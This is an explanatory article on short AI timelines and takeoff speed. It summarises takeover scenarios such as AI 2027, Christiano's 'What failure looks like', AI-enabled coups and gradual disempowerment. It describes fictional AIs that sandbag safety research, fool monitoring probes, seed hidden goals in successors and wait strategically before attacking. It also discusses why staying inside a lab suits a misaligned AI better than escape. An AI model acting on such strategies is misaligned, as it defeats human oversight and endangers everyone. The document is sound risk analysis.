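# AI catastrophe scenarios with short timelines: how they would unfold, how fast, and whether to prioritise them

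## What are short AI timelines, and how do they differ from a fast takeoff?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Short timelines put that date within about five years of the forecast. Takeoff is the period between AI that can do AI research without human help and AI that far outstrips people at nearly everything. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate, and someone can hold a firm view on one while having no idea about the other. People often confuse them because the best-known accounts of AI catastrophe combine short timelines with a very fast takeoff.

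### What forecasters are dating

Much of the disagreement over dates arises because people are predicting different milestones. The most familiar is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses to mean AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A February 2026 piece in *Nature* set a lower bar and argued that existing systems already qualified. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets a somewhat higher bar than the *Nature* piece and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud from below and plan for it, but once the mist starts to thicken they can't name the step at which they entered it.

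For planning, Ord prefers to use transformative AI as the milestone, which he defines by its effects. It is AI that changes the world on the scale of civilisation. Examples include AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress, leaves half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals. He prefers this milestone because most plans should produce results before it, since anything that comes to fruition later is likely to be heavily disrupted. Superintelligence is more advanced still, and means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

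An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that the people who built or use it did not intend and would not endorse. AI takeover is the outcome in which misaligned systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. OpenAI also lists a separate danger, an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Because a bare claim that AI "might go wrong" is hard to assess, researchers write threat models, which set out the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe, in enough detail that a critic can dispute a specific step.

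### Reading a timeline

A timeline is properly a probability distribution over the years in which an event might happen, with some probability left for never, though people usually quote it as a single year. Ord's example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure in the short-timelines camp. It is his distribution, as of early 2026, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

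The mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the single most likely year of arrival, is 2028. He gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, because most of the probability is spread over later years, each less likely than 2028. His median, the year by which he gives arrival a 50% chance, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

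These numbers differ because the distribution is skewed: AI can't arrive in the past, but it could take decades. The lognormal, a standard skewed distribution, illustrates the size of the effect. If the logarithm of the waiting time has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mode is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$, the median is $e^{\mu}$ and the 90th percentile is $e^{\mu+1.28\sigma}$. If the mode is two years away and the median four, roughly where Kokotajlo's are, $\sigma$ is about 0.83. The 10th percentile then falls in 2027, which matches his, but the 90th falls about twelve years away, around 2038, while his falls after 2050. His late tail is therefore much heavier than the lognormal's, presumably because he takes seriously the chance that something delays AI for a long time.

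A single year such as "2030" doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Ord suspects that most people would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, but Kokotajlo's forecast is spread much more widely. Ord divides it by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

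"Short timelines" can refer to a person's view, when their median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is close, or to a scenario in which it arrives soon, which people can study even if their median is much later. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, but he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He therefore believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. These claims can sound like a disagreement when different people make them, but they are consistent with the same probability distribution.

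The milestone a forecast uses matters as much as the forecast's shape. The interview page *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among the common mistakes. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is a lower bar than matching top experts at nearly everything, so the new date doesn't replace the 2030 in Ord's example, though the date for that later milestone has probably moved too.

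### What takeoff measures

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) defined it as the time between near human-level AI and AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also offered a more economic endpoint, when AI does almost all productive work. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts earlier, measuring the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The definition at the start of this section measures from when AI can automate AI research, and counts a takeoff as fast if it lasts about a year or less.

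Forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed can mislead because both depend on how the forecaster defines AGI. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, points out that people with the very shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. A milder version would arrive earlier but leave more progress to be made before superintelligence, so these forecasters appear to expect a short timeline and a long takeoff. With a stricter definition, the same forecasters would predict a later date for AGI and a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence.

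Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that improves AI reaches vastly superhuman ability within months. Little changes in the physical world during those months, and then technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, this self-improvement loop starts only once machines have also automated the physical side of making AI. The change is then more gradual and outsiders see signs of it earlier, but even then the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or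 only keep it from stagnating.

All three views share a 2028 timeline, but their consequences differ greatly. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons, whoever is ahead probably has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. The same six-month lead gives only a commercial advantage if automated science adds half a percentage point to economic growth.

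Takeoff speed should also be expressed as a probability distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates how long AI will take to go from handling nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the greatest human minds in nine out of ten fields. It gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than four and 75% that it lasts less than ten. These are one blogger's estimates, using endpoints he chose, but they show how wide the uncertainty can be even for someone who expects a fairly short gap.

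### Four combinations

Timelines can be short or long, and takeoff can be fast or slow, which gives four cases. Much of the detail about them comes from Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that sketches worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some of the rest comes from Cotra's account of takeoff.

| | Fast takeoff (about a year or less) | Slow takeoff (several years) |
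|---|---|---|
| Short timeline (within about five years) | One of today's leading American AI companies automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within months, while most industries and governments have barely begun to use AI. | The same companies automate AI research just as early, but further progress waits on chips, factories and robots, so people live for years alongside AI of roughly human ability. |
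| Long timeline (the 2040s, say) | Society has used weaker AI for decades when a new method, running on a huge stock of existing hardware, reaches superintelligence within months. | AI improves gradually in a world long used to it, perhaps with China in front, and institutions can put human-level AI to work on safety for years before superintelligence. |

A short timeline does not necessarily mean a fast takeoff. The timeline depends on how hard it is to automate AI research, while the speed of takeoff depends on how much progress that automated research yields and whether something slower, such as building hardware, holds it back.

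Timelines and takeoff speed may still be correlated, but people disagree about the direction. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman called short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant" and thought a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came early. His main reason was that there would be less compute overhang, the stock of computing hardware that a better algorithm could exploit all at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside attempt to state OpenAI's case as strongly as possible, adds that coordination is easier while the leading companies are few, Western and mostly willing to admit the risk. It doesn't fully endorse the case it presents. A commenter replied that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

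Forethought and Cotra both expect the opposite, that later AGI would come with a slower takeoff. If each improvement in AI is hard to find, AGI will arrive late and progress beyond it will also be slow. Forethought adds that AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. AI will probably automate the fastest of these feedback loops first, so an early takeoff would come mainly from better software.

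This second case looks stronger today, partly because the overhang argument Altman made in 2023 has weakened. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimates that the world's available computing power triples every year. If that rate had held from 2023, an algorithm that arrived in 2028 would have about 240 times as much hardware to run on. An arrival that seems early today would therefore no longer come before the hardware buildup, as Altman's argument requires. But both sides claim only a correlation, and all four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed remain possible.

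### How "short" got shorter

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report that argued for more work on early scenarios, defined "AI soon" as within two decades, or by 2035, and "AI later" as the five or so decades after that. Cotton-Barratt called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary and noted that almost everyone thought "later" much more likely. In 2026, Forethought classed full automation of AI research by 2035 as *medium* timelines and used "short" for automation by the end of 2027.

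"'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (2025), an essay by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, describes the change. Before ChatGPT, she recalls, advocates of short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin at once because it might take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would happen in the next 30 years or so and wanted to work on present-day harms such as bias and surveillance. Short timelines needed so much defending that one 2016 post took 8,500 words to argue for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, according to Ord, many staunch proponents of long timelines were themselves saying 10 or 20 years.

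One reader of Toner's essay objected that this shift had happened only in tech circles. When a room full of computational physicists was asked whether AI could soon replace them, they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The objection is fair, since the shift is among people who follow AI closely. Part of the dispute is whether those people can predict AI's progress better than the physicists can or just understand physics less well.

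Wiblin describes expert timelines lengthening during 2025 and then shortening abruptly from December, when a new generation of coding agents impressed programmers. Writers still use different cut-offs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives its forecast for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, a year later than Forethought's cut-off. A claim about "short timelines" therefore needs a milestone and a date before anyone can check it.

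### Why early scenarios get separate treatment

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, we already know a good deal about the situation. Ord would expect the same American president, the same major players and the same main technologies. By 2035, the leading companies may have failed in a crash, China may make its own advanced chips, and the core methods may be new (nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models). Analysts of an early scenario can name the likely developers, study the kind of system involved, and ask how particular governments would respond with their current laws and staff. On Forethought's 2027 timeline, there would be no binding international agreement on transformative AI and no major American government investment in AI safety research.

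Short timelines also limit how people can prepare. A doctorate, a new research field or a career inside a large government department takes years to become useful, and the early arrival of advanced AI would cut most of them short. That leaves work people can begin now with existing techniques and institutions. Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2015 that, with little time, it may be better to make assumptions about what sort of AI will arise and solve the problem for those cases than to look for a solution that covers every case.

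## How would a catastrophe unfold if transformative AI came within a few years?

*AI 2027* is the most detailed attempt to fix assumptions of this kind and work out their consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI agents of 2025 to an AI takeover. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Manuel, who reposted the first half on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it the best-researched report of its kind that he knew.

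The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers about dates. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, only faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The authors' medians for that milestone ranged from 2028 to 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland explains that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but Lifland says that setting the events a year later would have meant a lot of rewriting.

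### From coding agents to an automated laboratory

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because a company that automates its own research can advance faster than its rivals. By early 2026 its research progress multiplier is 1.5, meaning a week of work on algorithms with AI help yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. A new model, Agent-2, raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. OpenBrain decides not to release the model. Only the company's leaders, the immediate team, a few dozen American officials and Chinese spies know what it can do.

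In AI 2027, Agent-3 automates coding in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. But algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is only one part of research and experiments still need scarce chips. By June, algorithms improve ten times as fast, and most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to add.

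This stage requires AI to keep getting better at coding and that skill to carry over to long, messy research projects. Research also has to speed up a great deal even though the chip supply grows at its usual pace. The authors considered their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extends existing trends. They gave one year to the next stretch, in which AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at everything, but thought it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, it would last until the end of 2031, long enough for legislatures to act and for outsiders to study the systems.

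China starts the scenario a distant second, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its best company, DeepCent, is six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, and by late summer DeepCent is only two months behind. The theft matters mainly because having a close rival later makes any pause look dangerous. This part of the scenario would be less likely if OpenBrain had better security or if the Chinese government were content to stay well behind.

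### The misaligned successor

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. By this point Agent-4 is working against the company.

AI 2027 traces the problem to training. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part is meant to instil honesty. Outside a narrow set of questions with checkable answers, the graders can't distinguish honest claims from those that merely look honest, so they reward both. As a result, Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up some failures, but it isn't plotting anything. Longer and more intense training leads Agent-4 to favour doing AI research and gaining influence. It treats OpenBrain's rules as obstacles and recognises that its aims differ from the company's. It still works well on nearly everything, but it holds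 back on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and sets out to build a successor that serves Agent-4's aims.

The AI's misalignment is the step in the scenario with the least evidence behind it, as Lifland acknowledges on AXRP. The team had numerical models for timelines and takeoff but nothing comparable for alignment. They made the AI misaligned largely because that was their median view when they began, and he thinks the particular goals they gave it are perhaps 10% or 20% likely. So a reader could accept every forecast about capabilities and still doubt that the AI would be misaligned, for instance because they expect ordinary training to instil the intended goals well enough.

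Readable reasoning could break the chain at the same point. Today's models work through problems partly in written English, which people can check. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 and Agent-4 instead reason in long strings of numbers, called neuralese, because these carry far more information than words. According to *AI 2027*, no leading company was known in 2025 to have built this into its best models. It adds that if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, and hopes that researchers considering neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the scenario.

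### Six votes to four

OpenBrain's monitoring picks up signs of trouble. Agent-4 performs better on some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as though it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. But the probes are known to raise false alarms, and each oddity has an innocent explanation. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3.

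In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The White House responds by putting officials on an Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that the evidence against it is circumstantial and that DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes six to four to continue.

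The decision isn't presented as inevitable, since the result would have been reversed if two members had changed their minds. It is made this way because the warning signs are ambiguous, the rival is close and very few people have a say. Clear proof of sabotage, a one-year lead or a deal with China that both sides could verify might have changed it. Alexander drew a practical lesson from how few people have a say. He thinks that if events move this fast, there is no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, and the outcome depends on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how willing its other employees are to object.

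### The two endings

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust by giving excellent advice and playing ordinary office politics extremely well. Senior officials come to depend on it. The scenario dates the last plausible chance of human control to December 2027, when life is improving for most people.

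The public gets Agent-5 in 2028. America and China, each afraid of falling behind, set up special zones where AI directs the building of factories with little regulation. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems negotiate an end to the arms race. Both systems are misaligned, and the treaty replaces them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves only their aims. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

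Even Alexander doubts that the factories could be built so quickly. He compares the effort to Willow Run, where Ford, with almost unlimited money and support, took three years to go from a government request to producing a bomber every hour. The scenario assumes that superintelligence could do a similar conversion in one year. If he is right, the ending would come later, but the people in the scenario would still have lost control in 2027.

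AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarises the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The company then returns to models that reason in English, uses weaker models to read that reasoning, and builds a superintelligence that turns out to be aligned. The American AI strikes a deal with China's, which is still misaligned. Lifland admits that the people in this version succeed without having good grounds for confidence. He and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending that would work even if alignment took much longer than a few months, but couldn't find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic. They don't recommend either path. In July 2026, when the same group published its own proposal, Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade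 or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The more detailed the story is, the less likely it is that all of it will happen. If it had six main steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the probability of all six would be about 26%, and including its specific details would lower that much further. But the failure of one step wouldn't always prevent the catastrophe. If China never steals the weights, for example, competition between American companies could create the same pressure to continue.

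The assumption that a single company would dominate has held up worst. Lifland says the team chose it in early 2024 because OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and that they now think a close race is more likely. In the AI Futures Project's variant, OpenBrain has two American competitors, each only a month behind. Having more competitors increases the number of people able to check one another, but it also means more companies are afraid to slow down.

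### What the other scenarios share with it

Joshua Clymer, then a researcher at Redwood Research, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. His fictional company, OpenEye, also trains AI agents, uses them to automate its own research and ends up with a model whose reasoning its staff can no longer follow. The model hides its aims while the company gives it more and more of the work. It attacks sooner than Consensus-1 does, before it has a complete industrial base. As Lifland remembers the plot, it releases a pandemic for which it already has vaccines, and supplies them only to countries that agree to help it. Relying on some people to survive and cooperate makes the plan quicker but leaves more that could go wrong.

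The best-known forerunner of both stories is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies, he argued, might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought people could solve alignment, but that things could easily go wrong during such a rapid change. He also expected the American government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

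Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would reach superintelligence first. He wanted America to build a large enough lead that it could give up some of it to work on safety. *AI 2027* shows how that plan might fail. In its scenario, OpenBrain starts with a lead, loses most of it to theft, and is then unwilling to give up the rest for safety. Aschenbrenner would probably reply that this shows the need for much better security, which he had also called for.

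In all three accounts, AI learns to do AI research, a company uses it to develop the next generation, and progress accelerates until people can't properly check what the systems produce. Rivalry discourages anyone from stopping. Most importantly, a company is already using the decisive systems internally before the public sees them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in July and releases a cheap version of Agent-3. Two months later it is using Agent-4, which outsiders learn about only through a leak. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean external release, so the institute doesn't see models that are only used internally. A law that applies only once a product goes on sale would also not cover the decisive system.

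Lifland thinks that staying inside the company would also usually suit a misaligned AI better than escaping. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped copy would have little to run on and would soon fall behind the systems still inside. Its escape might also alert people to the danger. If the AI stays, the company gradually lets it make strategic decisions, and government offices do the same once they see how much more their rivals get done with it. He makes exceptions for an AI that can't control its successor's goals, and so will lose its position anyway, and for one that other companies' systems are about to expose.

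### When people use AI to seize power

A catastrophe can follow from the same events even if the AI does exactly what it is told. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a head of state, a company's chief executive or a few officials might use advanced AI to take over a country. Anyone who tried this in the past needed many helpers, who could refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the parliament building. If AI can do the work of soldiers, analysts and civil servants, a would-be ruler needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

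Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey that leader personally, regardless of the law. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty that stays hidden while the army and the civil service adopt the model. The model might also pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, cyber operations or weapons design, while everyone else has much weaker ones.

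A fast takeoff makes each of these easier, because even a short lead can become a decisive strategic advantage. At Agent-4's pace of a year of algorithmic progress every week, a two-month lead over another company amounts to eight or nine years of progress. A group inside the leading company could have abilities that no court, army or competitor can match, before most people know those abilities exist. There would also be little time to write rules about who may use them and for what.

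Automation also weakens employees' power to check their company. At most companies today, a walkout by the senior researchers would stop the project. In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts requiring security clearances in May 2027 and uses the process to sideline or dismiss people sympathetic to AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. Losing them does the company little harm because AI already does so much of the work.

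This threat doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, which is the weakest part of the argument in *AI 2027*. If alignment proves easy, an AI takeover becomes much less likely, but whoever controls the AI has a more reliable tool. Lifland concedes that even the slowdown ending may leave very few people in power. He thinks the risk of this would be much lower with three evenly matched companies than with one, though he also suspects that whichever company had the government's trust could crush the others.

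Most of the remedies in the coups report are meant to put more people in a position to refuse. Companies could train their models to reject requests to help with a coup, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. The main doubt about the threat is how soon AI could replace soldiers. Human soldiers give a country some protection, so a coup in the first months of a takeoff would probably have to work through persuasion, blackmail or an existing chain of command.

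### Would the defenders have advanced technology too?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the last stage of *AI 2027* rather than its dates. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. The scenario's charts show medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, so he argues that people should also have far better protection against disease by then.

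Buterin starts with the biological attack. Better ventilation and air cleaning might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that tell people within hours whether they are infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a reduction on that scale would stop even measles from spreading. Constant monitoring of the environment for unfamiliar viruses would make it hard for a new one to spread worldwide unnoticed. An attack might still harm people, but he claims that a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose.

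He says all this depends on three conditions. Local authorities, whether people or AI, must run physical security independently of the leading AI. The leading AI must be unable to hack every defence at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He is optimistic about defending against hacking, because developers with equally good tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He proposes that people guard against manipulation by running their own AI on their own devices to analyse what a more powerful system tells them.

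Buterin's criticism of how *AI 2027* ends is strong. A sudden and nearly total victory seems to require that nobody used two and a half years of miraculous technology for defence. The criticism is weaker against the part of the story where people lose control. By 2030 Consensus-1 runs the armed forces and advises the governments that would have to order the air filters and sensors. DeepCent's AI, the second most powerful, could have warned people but made a deal instead. Buterin's first condition therefore starts to fail during 2028, when the American military brings in Agent-5 and the two AI systems make their deal. That leaves little time to build the defences he describes.

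Alexander raises another difficulty, though he wasn't answering Buterin. In the scenario, the leading companies are a year or two ahead of the best open models, which anyone can download, and the intelligence explosion takes about as long. So when the leader passes human level, the public's models are only somewhat better than those of 2025 and too weak to act as a check. Governments may also press companies to hold back open models once AI becomes good at hacking. Buterin does accept that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, and says his argument gets stronger the longer timelines are.

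The disagreement depends on how far ahead the leading developer gets. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic precisely when one developer pulls far ahead, so he sees the race to build a single dominant AI as a danger in itself. Lifland now thinks several companies will probably stay close, which supports Buterin's case. But defence also requires at least some of the rival systems to be aligned, or to have goals too different for them to cooperate against people. Lifland said that if three companies all had misaligned AI, the systems could probably cooperate, though he was unsure.

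### Why a misaligned AI might wait

In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, asked why a system so far ahead of people would wait that long. Lifland answered that it loses almost nothing by waiting, because people already defer to it and are very unlikely to take back control. It also needs power stations, chip factories and robots that can run without human workers, which take years to build even at the scenario's speed. Some writers argue that an ambitious AI would hurry because distant galaxies are moving out of reach, but Lifland thinks that loss is too small to matter. He also admitted that the team hadn't thought hard about the exact timing.

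This account weakens Buterin's hope of deterrence. An AI that can be patient may wait until it can get around good defences, or until the people in charge ask it to run them. Waiting is risky for the AI if people are still investigating, because each extra year gives them another chance to find out what it is doing. Lifland's AI can ignore that risk only because hardly anyone in the story is still investigating by 2028.

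A takeover does not have to end in extinction either. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at below 50%, though he recalls that many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's building programme only slightly, and an AI that cared about them even a tiny amount might accept the delay.

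## How do these scenarios differ from slower routes to catastrophe?

In *AI 2027*, people lose control to a system that most of them have never heard of. In the slower threat models, AI systems openly do useful work across the economy, and people lose control by coming to depend on them. "Slow" here describes how people lose control, not when, so a slow route could begin in 2028 or in 2045.

### Getting what we can measure

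Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published the best-known account of this kind, *What failure looks like* (2019). It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make his society better is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so Christiano expects it to make people far better at achieving easily measured goals than hard-to-measure ones.

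People would therefore give AI measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit for a company or reported crime for a police force. With enough optimisation, improving the stand-ins would stop serving the real goals. The police force's AI would lower reported crime by suppressing complaints and hiding failures, and the company's AI would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people would notice and fix the measures. Eventually this would also become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI with measurable targets of its own. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a time, and any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

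Christiano's second problem is AI that seeks influence for its own purposes. Such a system would do well in training in order to be given more responsibility. He doesn't know how often training would produce one. He takes some comfort from how gradually training changes a model, since the model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for this strategy to work. But if influence-seeking systems did appear, they would be hard to identify and remove, because promoting systems that seem honest also promotes those that are best at seeming honest. The inspectors would have to be AI systems too, and might also be seeking influence.

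At first these systems would mostly be useful. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company steals its customers' money. Such failures could warn people of worse to come, though Christiano points out that a society good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Eventually the world would rely on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack could then set off the collapse. The failure might also happen quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that the army ignores it. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. People would have no alternative to them, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement.

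*AI 2027* contains both problems on a smaller scale. Agent-3 flatters its users because the graders reward claims that merely look honest, and Agent-4 does good work while it gathers influence. Christiano anticipated this in his post, writing that a fast enough takeoff would leave the basic problems the same but move them inside an AI lab. The main change is that fewer people can see them. Millions of people use the systems in his story, while at most a few hundred know about Agent-4 before the leak.

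### When people are no longer needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route they call gradual disempowerment, which, unlike Christiano's story, doesn't require AI that pursues the wrong goals. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries largely because they needed them, and that freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. If AI does almost all the work, a government can neglect its people and be just as rich and well armed.

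The process starts with jobs. Duvenaud accepts the point, often made by economists, that there is always more work to do and that people can find employment at some wage even alongside much more productive machines. But he thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they produce. Firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. He expects that letting a human surgeon operate will one day look just as irresponsible. Employers who kept people in important jobs out of loyalty would lose business to those who didn't.

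People would lose political influence next. Citizens who live on state payments would have good reason to spend their time campaigning for bigger ones, and governments would have good reason to shut them out of politics. Culture could also drift once AI systems produce much of it and talk mostly to one another. In the past, groups with sufficiently harmful customs tended to die out or change. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. But ideas that spread among AI systems could survive without keeping any people alive.

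Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that well-aligned AI would warn people about all this and help them stop it, but he doubts that would be enough. Even when everyone sees a disaster coming, they can fail to coordinate, as happened before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let the public have AI that is fully on its side, since such AI could organise very effective protests against them. Officials would then have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else would have a restricted version.

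Self-interest probably protects people better than Duvenaud's argument suggests, at least if they already have power. Shareholders and ministers don't want to give up their own control, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were about to. They could still lose it through competition. Suppose one firm tells its AI to win, while a rival tells its AI to win but keep the staff in charge. The first firm should pull ahead because its AI has fewer constraints, but the rival's staff lose their power only if the gap grows large enough to put the rival out of business. So if alignment is solved, it seems more likely that a few people would keep control and most would lose it than that everyone would lose it.

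### How slow is slow?

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano said that the post's first part was "misleading" because it is easy to read as a story about decades of decline. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technology, so the period in which people lose control could look very brief from outside. If there were a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the sun) in 2050, he wrote, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought AI-controlled robots might take over within about a year of things going badly wrong, which is faster than in *AI 2027*, where the attack comes two and a half years after people lose control.

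Carl Shulman, who was arguing with him in those comments, doubted that a half-controlled world would last even that long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to align later systems better and undo the damage, and that they would go on to lose nearly everything if the damage could no longer be undone. He imagined one exception, a patchwork in which AI systems take over America and China while Japan's stay under human control.

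Duvenaud expects a mixture of the slow and fast routes. He thinks disempowerment is already happening in a few small ways and may continue until much of the military runs on AI and citizens have little control over the state. A coup or some other quick seizure of power would then complete it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that faster disasters could come first, and that any world that survived them would still face gradual disempowerment. On his view, a company that kept its AI aligned through a takeoff like OpenBrain's would have escaped only the first danger.

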